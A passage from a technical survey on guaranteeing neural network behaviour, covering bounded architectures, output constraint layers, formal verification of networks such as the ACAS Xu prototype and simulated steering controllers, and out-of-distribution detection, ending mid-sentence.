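In a ReLU network without normalization, the kernel grows with the input, because doubling a large input roughly doubles the gradients of the first layer's parameters. Layer normalization divides those gradients by the spread of the signals, which also doubles, so the growth cancels and Θ(x, x) stays below some constant C for every x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Θ(x, xᵢ) can't exceed C either, so a finite sum of these terms is also bounded.

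The published formula for the bound is wrong, although the conclusion still holds. The formula is n·√(C·M/λ), where n is the number of training examples, M is the largest absolute training output, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between the examples, which is small when the kernel barely distinguishes some of them. Multiplying every training output by 4 also multiplies the expected output by 4, but it only doubles this bound. For example, suppose a network that begins with a linear layer and a normalization is trained on a single example with output 100. For such a network Θ(x, x) equals C everywhere, so λ = C and the formula gives a bound of √100 = 10, but the trained network outputs 100 on that example.

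The proof multiplies three estimates and takes one square root too many in each. Without the extra roots, the bound is n·C·M/λ, which correctly gives 100 for the single example. A standard argument for kernels tightens this to M·√(n·C/λ). Both bounds can be very loose. With 1,000 examples, C = 1, M = 1 and λ = 0.001, the corrected bound is a million and the tighter one is 1,000, even though outputs never exceeded 1 in training.

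The theorem bounds only the average output over random starting points, so it would allow half of the trained networks to output 1,000,000 and the other half −1,000,000. It also assumes infinite width, although networks with 128 units per layer behaved as predicted in small experiments. Those with a single normalization layer leveled off outside the training range, while those without one continued along a straight line.

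The bound also depends on how training reaches the final parameters. Proposition 3.4 in the paper shows that, even with layer normalization, no single bound covers every parameter setting that fits the training data as well as possible. The construction adds a huge positive constant to one signal before the normalization and its negative to another. These two signals then determine the standard deviation almost alone, so the normalization divides every ordinary input by nearly the same number, and the next layer reverses the division. The network behaves as if it had no normalization until the input becomes comparable to the constant, which can be arbitrarily large.

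An engineer can avoid these restrictions for a particular trained network by computing a bound from its parameters, which requires no averaging or infinite width. After normalization, the squares of m signals add up to at most m. If the output is a weighted sum of those signals plus a constant b, its absolute value is at most |b| + ‖w‖·√m, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 128 signals, ‖w‖ = 0.5 and b = 0, the output can't exceed 5.7 for any input. The bound requires every path through the network to pass through the normalization, and if the layer also has learned scaling factors, the weights must include them. An engineer could also use the bound to detect the construction in Proposition 3.4, because undoing the division takes huge weights, which make the bound huge.

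Layer normalization did not reduce accuracy in the paper's experiment on proteins. The researchers trained the networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. Within the training range, networks with normalization explained 59 to 60% of the variation in the target, and the network without it explained 58%. On the larger proteins, networks with normalization explained 50% and the network without it explained 31%. XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, is also bounded everywhere because trees output only finitely many values, but it explained only 27% on the larger proteins.

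### Functions that only rise

Some quantities never fall when an input rises. For example, a faster or heavier car with the same brakes needs at least as much distance to stop. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) use this property to train a network that provably never underestimates the true function anywhere in a chosen domain. They point out that weaker assumptions give guarantees only close to the training examples.

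First they cover the domain with boxes. Then they train a network g whose value at the lowest corner of each box is at least the true value at the highest corner. They also ensure that g itself never decreases, by allowing only weights of zero or more and a nonlinear step that never decreases. For any input x in a box, it follows that

g(x) ≥ g(lowest corner) ≥ f(highest corner) ≥ f(x).

A finite number of checks proves a statement about infinitely many inputs. If a check fails, the engineer can enlarge the network and retrain it.

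Larger boxes force the network to overestimate more. Suppose a car needs v²/10 meters to stop from v meters per second. With a box from 20 to 30 meters per second, the network has to output at least 90 meters at a speed of 20, where the true distance is 40. With a box from 20 to 21, the minimum output falls to 44.1 meters. Narrow boxes are practical for one variable, but with six variables, halving every side multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

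The researchers applied the method to an aircraft simulation with six inputs. The aircraft takes an action only if the output is below a threshold, so an underestimate could trigger the action when it is unsafe. An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 but overestimated the true value at only 65.1% of test points. The network guaranteed to overestimate had an error of 309.3. Most of this error came from the grid, whose 150,000 points amount to only about seven values per input. The required values at the box corners were 262.7 too high on average. The researchers still considered the result acceptable because the aircraft would take the action less often, but only when it was safe.

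An ordinary network trained on outputs raised by 300 overestimated at all 75,000 test points, with an error of 302.6. Requiring a proof therefore sacrificed little accuracy compared with adding a safety margin that only passed every test.

Data can refute the monotonicity assumption but never confirm it, as with a Lipschitz constant. If the measurements are exact, a single pair of examples in which a higher input gives a lower output is enough to disprove it. The guarantee also ends at the edge of the domain, since the true value may rise without limit for inputs above the highest corner.

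### Limits built into the output

Engineers often know little about the true function but can state which outputs are acceptable. Fixed limits are easy to enforce with a clamp, which replaces any output beyond them with the nearest limit. If the true value always lies within the limits, a clamp can reduce the error but never increase it. It does harm when the limits are wrong, because the model then can't output the correct value even if the data would have taught it to.

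Limits that change with the situation need a more flexible layer. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, present ConstraintNet, which receives the acceptable region as an additional input. If the region is a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, with corners v₁, …, v_M, the output is

σ₁v₁ + … + σ_M v_M,

where the softmax function supplies positive weights σᵢ that sum to 1. Such a weighted average always lies inside the region, for any input and any parameters the network may have learned. For example, a controller that follows the car ahead might currently be allowed to choose an acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s². With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, it chooses 0. During training, each example appears with many different valid regions, so that the network learns to give the same answer whichever region it receives.

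ConstraintNet needs an expert, a set of rules or a second neural network to supply the acceptable region. In one example, it locates a person's nose inside a box that a face detector might supply. If the detector draws the box around a coffee cup, ConstraintNet will locate a nose on the cup. The guarantee covers only the region ConstraintNet is given, so the detector has to draw the right box even on unfamiliar inputs.

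*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) enforces limits of the form b_low(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ b_up(x), where y is the vector of outputs and the coefficients A and the limits may depend on the input x. A final layer leaves acceptable outputs unchanged and uses a single formula to move the others to the boundary. For example, if the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5) to (4, 4). The network trains with this layer in place, so it learns to work with the correction.

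The formula assumes that the inequalities are independent, so A can't have more rows than there are outputs. It also assumes that at every input some output satisfies all the inequalities. If this second assumption fails, the formula still produces a result, without any warning. For example, if a faulty rule requires a value of at least 5 and at most 3, and the network's initial output is 4, the layer adds 1, subtracts 1 and returns 4, which violates both limits.

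Min and Azizan also proved that if the underlying networks can approximate every function in some class, then with the layer they can still approximate every function in that class that obeys the limits. Correct limits can improve accuracy outside the region the training data covers, because they add information. In one test, the networks learned a function from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and had to predict it between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 1.85 for an ordinary network and 0.16 with the layer. A third network, trained with a penalty for violations instead of the layer, had an error of 2.36 and still broke the limits.

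The tradeoff is clearer in control. The researchers trained networks to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, with an objective that penalized long detours and strong steering commands. An ordinary network scored 422 on this objective, where lower is better, but repeatedly broke the safety limits. Penalizing violations in training raised the score to 480 and left some violations. With HardNet's layer, the network scored 519 with no violations, while a conventional safe controller without learning scored 948. The layer also made the network about twelve times slower to run, though it was still more than 200 times faster than the conventional controller.

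### Known behavior at the extremes

Banks use neural networks to imitate pricing functions that take a long time to compute. Mathematicians can often work out how such a function behaves for extreme inputs, even where there are no training examples. A call option, for instance, is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $100. If interest rates are zero, the option is worth almost exactly $900 when the share trades at $1,000, and almost nothing when it trades at $1.

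An ordinary network may miss this behavior. Networks with suitable units approach straight lines, but *Enforcing Asymptotic Behavior with DNNs for Approximation and Regression in Finance* warns that training may approach the correct line slowly or never. Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020) therefore build the correct behavior into the model in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*. According to the news article *Setting boundaries for neural networks*, they first fit a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, that has the right form at the extremes. They then train a network on the difference between the pricing function and the spline, and force the network's contribution to zero outside a chosen region. For the option above, the model would output about $900 at a share price of $1,000, whatever the network had learned.

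This resembles Otte's model, which also adds a limited correction to something trusted. Otte limits the size of the correction everywhere, whereas Antonov and colleagues limit where it applies. Their method should lose no accuracy at the extremes if the spline is right, and the network can still fit the data freely in between. They tested it on SABR, a common option-pricing model whose true values they could calculate for any parameters. At the time of the article, the software company Numerix planned to use the technique but had not put it into production.

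The approach works well in finance because the function being imitated is already known. If people know a relationship only from measurements, they have to assume how it behaves at the extremes. Even in finance, the guarantee covers only agreement with the pricing model, which the market may not follow in a crisis.

### Which model to choose

The choice depends mainly on what engineers can establish without the training data.

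| Known in advance | Suitable model | Guarantee | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few variables at a time separate the classes | Local models | An expert can check every decision | Small on Cubes, but large if the classes overlap in most projections |
| A formula that experts trust for all inputs | Formula with a capped correction | The output stays within the cap of the formula | 10% to 124% more error on the robot arm, depending on the cap |
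| The largest possible rate of change | Lipschitz interpolation | The interval contains the true value | None from clamping, but the interval is wide far from the data |
| The true value never falls as an input rises | Monotone network | No underestimate within the domain | Error of 309 instead of 3.3 in the aircraft test |
| Which outputs are acceptable | Clamp, ConstraintNet or HardNet | The output is acceptable | None if the true values obey the limits |
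| The true function's behavior at the extremes | Spline with a local network | The right form far from the data | None at the extremes if the spline is right |
| None of these | Layer normalization | The output stays below a computable limit | None on the proteins, but large if the true function keeps rising |

If several of these facts are available, engineers should usually use them together. For example, they can clamp the output of a network with layer normalization to a Lipschitz interval, so that the tighter of the two limits applies at each input. Before relying on any of the assumptions, they should search the data for counterexamples, which takes little effort and sometimes shows that one is false. They should also consider which error would be dangerous. A monotone network with an average error of 300 is useless for forecasting, but it may be ideal for deciding whether an aircraft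 has enough margin to act.

Most of these facts concern variables with a clear meaning, such as speed, torque or a share price. For a camera image, nobody can say whether the correct answer should rise or fall when one pixel gets brighter. Clamps and layer normalization still bound the output for images, but a more specific guarantee requires examining the trained network.

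## Proving a property over a whole region of inputs

Formal verification is a way to calculate how a trained network behaves across a whole region of inputs. The engineer describes the region mathematically and writes a specification, such as "the steering angle changes by less than one degree". A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the specification. A successful proof is a certificate for that network, region and specification, but it does not amount to approval by a regulator.

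The proof does not depend on where the training data lay, because the verifier uses only the network's parameters and the region. But a network often behaves badly where it had no training examples, so the specification may be false there. The engineer also has to know what behavior is acceptable on those inputs without data that show it.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One task, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some specifications limit how much the estimate can change when the readings change slightly. Others require the estimate to move in only one direction as certain readings shift, a property that Gauffriau and colleagues build into their networks. Six of the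 seven verifiers answered all 62 questions. They proved the specification in 39 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates it, in the other 23.

### A bound worked by hand

Consider a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.25. Testing a million inputs can't prove this, because infinitely many others remain. Bound propagation instead passes the whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and obtains a range that the output cannot leave. The simplest version, interval propagation, records only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

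1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2.
2. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second still lies between 0 and 2.
3. The smallest possible y is therefore 0 − 2 = −2, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1.

The specification is true, but the bound from −2 to 1, though sound, is too loose to prove it. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂. Otherwise y = −(x₁ + x₂). Neither expression is positive, so the true range is −2 to 0. Interval propagation overestimates because it ignores that both terms share the same inputs. For y to reach 1, the first term would have to be 1, which requires x₁ = 1, and the second would have to be 0, which requires x₁ = 0.

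Smaller regions reduce this error. The same steps give bounds of −1.5 to 0.5 for x₁ between 0 and 0.5, and −2 to 0.5 for x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Halving the range of x₁ therefore tightens the overall bounds to −2 to 0.5. Dividing that range into four pieces lowers the upper bound to 0.25, which proves the specification. Halving the range of x₂ instead leaves the upper bound at 1, so the improvement depends on which input's range is divided.

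### Tighter bounds and exact answers

Linear relaxation keeps track of how quantities depend on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. If the number z entering a ReLU can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then ReLU(z) is never below 0 and never above the line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so the first term is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The second ReLU never receives a negative number and needs no approximation. Therefore

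y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 ≤ 1/2.

This gives an upper limit of 0.5 without dividing the region. CROWN, an established algorithm, applies the same idea to networks with many layers. It is fast, but the gaps between the lines accumulate from layer to layer, so the final bound can be much too wide.

Branch and bound divides a question into parts when the bound is inconclusive, then keeps dividing the parts that remain open. It can divide the range of an input, as above, or split a ReLU into two cases, depending on whether the number it receives is negative or positive. In the example, the two cases for the first ReLU give y = −(x₁ + x₂) and y = −2x₂, so the upper limit drops to exactly 0. But each further ReLU can double the number of cases.

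Exact solvers settle every question, given enough time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced one of the best known, Reluplex, in 2017. It represents the network as linear equations and inequalities, plus one either-or condition for each ReLU, and searches for an input that violates the specification. It saves time by separating the two cases of a ReLU only when it has to. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. A network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

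| Method | Bound in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −2 to 1 | Very loose in larger networks |
| Interval propagation with x₁ halved | −2 to 0.5 | The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs |
| Linear relaxation | −2 to 0.5 | May fail to prove a true specification |
| Branch and bound on the first ReLU | −2 to 0 | Can take exponentially long |
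| Exact solver | −2 to 0 | Can take days even for a small network |

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers now run linear relaxation on graphics processors and combine it with branch and bound.

### Steering between clear weather and fog

For images, choosing the region is often the hardest part. Researchers usually let every pixel vary independently by a small amount. A region like this large enough to include a night-time image would also include countless images that no camera could produce. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, therefore tried a much narrower region with a physical meaning.

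Four networks learned to steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour using only a camera. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban road with tighter bends. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions, and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The smallest network has 5,152 ReLUs and the largest 101,888.

At regular positions along each road, the simulator produced the same view in clear conditions and in, for example, fog. The researchers then blended the two images:

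x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with brightness 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in the foggy one has brightness 0.4 at s = 0.5. The verifier handles only one unknown at each position, the strength s, instead of thousands of independent pixel values.

The researchers based the specification on the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car 2.164 meters, so a centered car has 0.668 meters to spare on each side. A constant steering error of Δ radians moves a car sideways by about v²T²Δ/(2L) in T seconds, where v is its speed and L is the distance between its axles. The researchers used T = 1.85 seconds, which they had fitted to the highway drives. An error of about 0.84 degrees then moves the car the full 0.668 meters, so they used that angle as the tolerance.

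At each position, the researchers measured the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and on the clear image. They averaged these differences over the route and compared the average with the tolerance. Brief errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, much as they do in a car's path. They had first used the difference on the worst single image, but this criterion rejected networks that drove well.

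The urban route has 133 positions, and the strength can differ at each one. Even ten strengths per position would give 10¹³³ combinations. But the largest possible average difference is the average of the largest differences at each position, so one can bound each position separately. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces at every position, which makes 2,128 small problems. CROWN solved them in a few minutes on one graphics processor. The number of pieces matters, because with only four per position, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance.

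On the highway, the verifier's verdicts matched how the networks drove in all six cases with fog, night or low sun. The network trained only on clear conditions received a certificate for fog and stayed in its lane there. It received none for night or low sun, and left its lane in both. The other network received certificates for all three conditions and stayed in its lane each time. The certificates for clear conditions are vacuous because the difference between the clear image and itself is zero.

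The results were less clear-cut on the urban road. The network trained only on clear conditions left its lane in fog, at night and in low sun, and received no certificate for any of them. For fog and low sun, calculating the average difference only at full strength would not have revealed the problem. It was 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, but it exceeded the tolerance at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 in low sun at s = 0.60.

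The car left its lane in drives at full strength, where the average was within the tolerance, so these intermediate values can't be the direct cause, although Ghalan and colleagues think they explain it. Perhaps the car made a long error in a single bend that the average hides, or it began to drift and received images unlike those recorded at the 133 positions. Nobody has driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there are predictions. The predicted failure in fog is also marginal, because the figure of 1.01 would fall to about 0.99 if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

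The urban network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier certified it for neither. No single strength of either condition, applied to the whole road, pushed the average above the tolerance. But when the strength could vary by position, the researchers found patterns that raised the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. They calculated these values from the network's actual outputs, so a tighter bound would not have changed the result. Real fog can be patchy, but it would rarely vary in a pattern that pushes the steering the same way at every position.

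The same network was certified for low sun, but the car still drifted by up to 0.67 meters, essentially the entire margin. At night, where the network had no certificate, the car drifted by no more than 0.30 meters. The calculation measures only what the disturbance adds to the steering, and with this network the car already drifted by up to 0.40 meters in clear conditions. A stricter specification would subtract that drift from the margin first.

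All the evidence comes from a simulator, and the blended images may not match real weather. Fog hides objects exponentially more as distance increases, so an even mix of a clear image and a foggy one does not look like fog of half the density. The researchers tried a physical formula for fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to the resulting images than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator renders it partly at random. The proof also does not cover anything absent from both images, such as dirt on the lens.

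Realistic images can also be described with a generator, a network that produces them. In one VNN-COMP task, a generator turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can treat the two as a single network with five inputs, and three verifiers solved all 21 problems of this kind. The certificates cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

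### When outputs change later inputs

A steering command changes a car's position, and therefore what its camera records next. In such a closed loop, engineers need to know what happens after many decisions in a row, so they calculate reachable sets, which contain all the outputs or later states that can arise from a given set of starting points.

A forward calculation begins with every permitted starting state. The verifier bounds the commands the network could give, applies the equations of motion to find every state that could follow, and repeats this for each time step. If none of these states is dangerous, the system is safe for the period considered.

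Small errors in the bounds can grow quickly. Suppose a controller measures the position x of a cart relative to a target and moves the cart by −x/2 every second. A cart that starts within 1 meter of the target is within 0.5 meters after one second and within 0.001 meters after ten. Interval propagation treats the position and the movement as independent, so it adds a position between −1 and 1 to a movement between −0.5 and 0.5 and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten seconds, the calculated range extends almost 58 meters on each side. Linear bounds avoid much of this growth because they preserve the relation between position and movement. Verifiers can also limit the growth by dividing the starting states into smaller sets.

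A backward calculation starts with the dangerous states and finds every state that could lead to them in one step. It repeats this until it finds no more earlier states, which proves safety, or reaches a permitted starting state, which shows a path from there to a dangerous state.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The ACAS Xu system issues turn advisories to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers computed a very large table of advisories, and researchers used 45 small neural networks to compress an early version of it by a factor of 1,000. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It selects either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network used depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

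These networks became a standard test for verifiers. Each specification usually covers one decision. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should output a turn. VNN-COMP includes 186 such problems. The original verification took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers solved each of the 186 problems within 116 seconds, proving 139 specifications and refuting 47.

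Even if all 186 properties held, the aircraft could still collide. The turn might come too late, or a later advisory might reverse it. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analyzed whole encounters by working backward:

1. They divided all collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into 1,267,200 groups.
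2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept those where the network gave the advisory that led to the collision.
4. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

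Because the inputs are rounded, there are only finitely many states to check, and the method works for a network of any size or type. But a proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the same way. A collision path might also exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one they found on the original networks.

The assumptions favored the system. The other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the protected aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately. The search still found collisions in the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one case, the protected aircraft flew too slowly to avoid the collision, even though it began to turn as soon as the other came within range. In another, it was already moving away from the other aircraft's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

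A third collision came after a 159-second encounter. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

Simulations would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the aircraft could start at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. In the same-altitude simulations, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

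The rounded system was also proved to have no collisions when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. However, it checks for collisions only once a second and could miss one between checks, because two aircraft approaching each other at 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. At 964 feet per second, just below the proved range, aircraft did collide under the original networks.

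Forward calculations can include more real-world complications, such as sensor errors and a pilot's delay. In earlier work on a simpler version of the system, a forward method needed 227 hours of processor time for one pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's method proved safety for the same speeds in about a minute, using the larger networks but without those complications.

### Later proofs for closed loops

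Researchers have since proved closed-loop safety for several small controllers. The ARCH-COMP competition compares verifiers on such problems, and in 2026 four verifiers attempted 12 tasks. In one task, a network controls the speed of a car following another car that suddenly slows down. All four proved that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds, and each proof took at most 3.2 seconds.

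Another task uses a system related to ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. Verifiers proved that they would for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always responded in the least helpful way the advisory allowed. At 22.5 feet per second, the system was safe with an average response but not with the least helpful one. At 25.5 and 28.5, it was unsafe with either response.

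Some of these failures were unavoidable. At 25.5 feet per second, from the closest starting position, even the strongest climb the model permits leaves only about 99.5 feet after two seconds, so no controller could have met the specification. When a verifier finds a counterexample, engineers should therefore check that an acceptable action existed before retraining the network.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For a robot avoiding an obstacle, the verifier CORA took 412 seconds to prove an ordinary network safe and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. The choice of verifier also matters. In a task with a small drone, CORA finished in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only on a set of starting states a trillion times smaller, with each of six starting ranges reduced by a factor of 100.

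All these proofs depend on the description of the surrounding system. Three verifiers proved that a network controls a pendulum correctly if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation with the same network.

The networks were also small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. No verifier solved a spacecraft docking task, although simulations of it looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the task's safety rule, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. JuliaReach did prove that the rule held for half the range of starting speeds.

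### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they consider only one decision. The table shows some results from VNN-COMP 2025 for α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier. A question counts as solved if the verifier proves the specification or finds a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, single decisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
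| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% |
| Larger photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 seconds | 95.6% |
| VGG-16, an older image network | 138 million | At most 6 hours for all 18 questions | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a question is. In some VGG-16 questions only one pixel can vary, so most ReLUs have only one possible case. The transformers, whose design is closer to that of language models, are about 2,000 times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound. The tool Relusplitter can make a question harder without changing what the network computes, by rewriting the network so that more of its ReLUs have two possible cases. In a task built with this tool, α,β-CROWN solved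 77.7% of the questions.

The percentages do not measure how often these networks are safe. For traffic signs, every solved question had a counterexample. For the photographs and the transformers, the task organizers had removed questions that a simpler method could answer, so α,β-CROWN would have solved a larger share of an unfiltered set.

The neural network verification competition still focuses on scale and speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon, in which the organizers again ran all the verifiers on standard hardware.

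### How a certificate can mislead

A loose bound is the least dangerous failure, because it can only leave a safe network without a certificate. Engineers can then divide the region further or wait longer for an answer. Failures are more serious when a certificate exists but the system is still unsafe.

The verifier may contain a mistake. One VNN-COMP task consists of 50 questions that all have hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is false. The verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed the task and found all 50 counterexamples with its own verifier. Rounding can also make a proof wrong, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Another verifier, NNV, reported 190 proofs for the small photographs. When the organizers allowed differences of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 of these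 proofs were wrong. Engineers can reduce the risk of false proofs by using a second verifier and by requiring a small margin in the specification.

The region a proof covers may be too small to matter. In a VNN-COMP task about indoor robots, the winning verifier solved 99% of the questions, but the task covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter, and a robot's camera moves much further in ordinary use. Before relying on a certificate, engineers should count how many recorded inputs fall inside its region. They should also compare the region with the operational design domain, since recorded inputs may omit rare conditions.

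A specification may permit the outcome that engineers want to prevent. For example, one specification for an object detector holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the right object after a small change to the image. A detector could satisfy it and also report a second, nonexistent object, which might make a car brake suddenly. Engineers can look for such gaps by asking whether the hazard could still occur if the specification held everywhere.

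A partial proof can be useful if the system can detect when the proof applies. In the ACAS Xu prototype, for example, engineers could use the rounded networks only at speeds for which they have a proof, and use the original table at all others. They would first have to account for the time between the one-second checks and show that the table itself is safe.

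## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back

A certificate covers only a region specified in advance, and a deployed system will still receive inputs outside it. The system can handle those inputs without using the model. To do this, it needs out-of-distribution detection, which decides at run time whether an input is too unlike the training data to trust the model with it. It also needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a stored table, a person or a safe stop.

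### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector calculates a score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs, and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold τ. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes most of the common scores, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) adds scores that estimate density.

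| Score | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Takes the largest softmax probability | ReLU networks can be very confident far from the data |
| Energy | Calculates log Σ e^(f_k), where f_k is the network's score for class k | It depends on the same outputs as confidence |
| Distance | Measures how far the input's internal signals are from those of training examples | The network may have learned to ignore what makes the input unusual |
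| Density | Estimates how common such inputs are in the training data | Flexible density models can rate unfamiliar inputs as common |
| Activation pattern | Looks for unusually large internal signals, or caps them | A new kind of input may not produce them |
| Sensitivity | Changes the input slightly and measures how the confidence responds | An attacker can push the score in a direction the method does not guard against |

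Energy can distinguish between inputs that have the same confidence. Class scores of (12, 10) and (2, 0) both give a confidence of 88%, but their energies are about 12.1 and 2.1. This difference helps detect unfamiliar inputs if they produce weaker signals, as Kang and colleagues found for many networks.

Every detector can make two kinds of error. It can reject a familiar input, which is a false alarm, or accept an unfamiliar one, which is a miss. Raising the threshold score for acceptance reduces misses but increases false alarms. Researchers often summarize performance over all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

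A detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Stoica and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against six unfamiliar datasets. One component of their detector, a smoothed version of an established score, had an average AUC of 84%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it missed 54% of the unfamiliar ones.

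Rare events make the errors harder to live with. Suppose that one in 1,000 inputs is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, it produces these results:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unfamiliar inputs | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 familiar inputs | 49,950 | 949,050 |

Fewer than 2% of the rejected inputs are unfamiliar, but the detector has reduced the share of inputs reaching the model that are unfamiliar from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the fallback takes little effort, but not if a person has to examine every alarm. For 90% of the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 9,500 familiar inputs.

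### Measured detection fails under attack

The 95% in this example would come from tests on unfamiliar inputs that the testers chose. The rate can be very different on other unfamiliar inputs, especially ones selected to deceive the detector.

*Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) tested detectors on images of random noise, which should be trivial to recognize as unfamiliar. One of the best detectors used outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. On CIFAR-10, it separated noise from photographs with an AUC of 98.8%. Meinke and Hein then searched a limited region around each of 200 noise images for the input that made the network most confident. Every search found an input on which the network was more confident than on a typical photograph, and the AUC fell to zero.

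Defenses against such attacks have a poor record. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that almost all the earlier defenses they tested did worse than guessing under a stronger attack. Stoica and colleagues still describe leading detectors as highly susceptible. Their own method adds random noise to several copies of an input and scores each copy. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the median is already high and the scores barely vary. Under attack, it improved the AUC by up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. This evidence is experimental, so a better attack could still defeat the method.

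### Proving low confidence far from the data

Meinke and Hein's remedy, CCU, changes how the classifier calculates its probabilities. It adds two density estimates, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar ones, which it learns from a large collection of other images. With M classes, the probability of class y is

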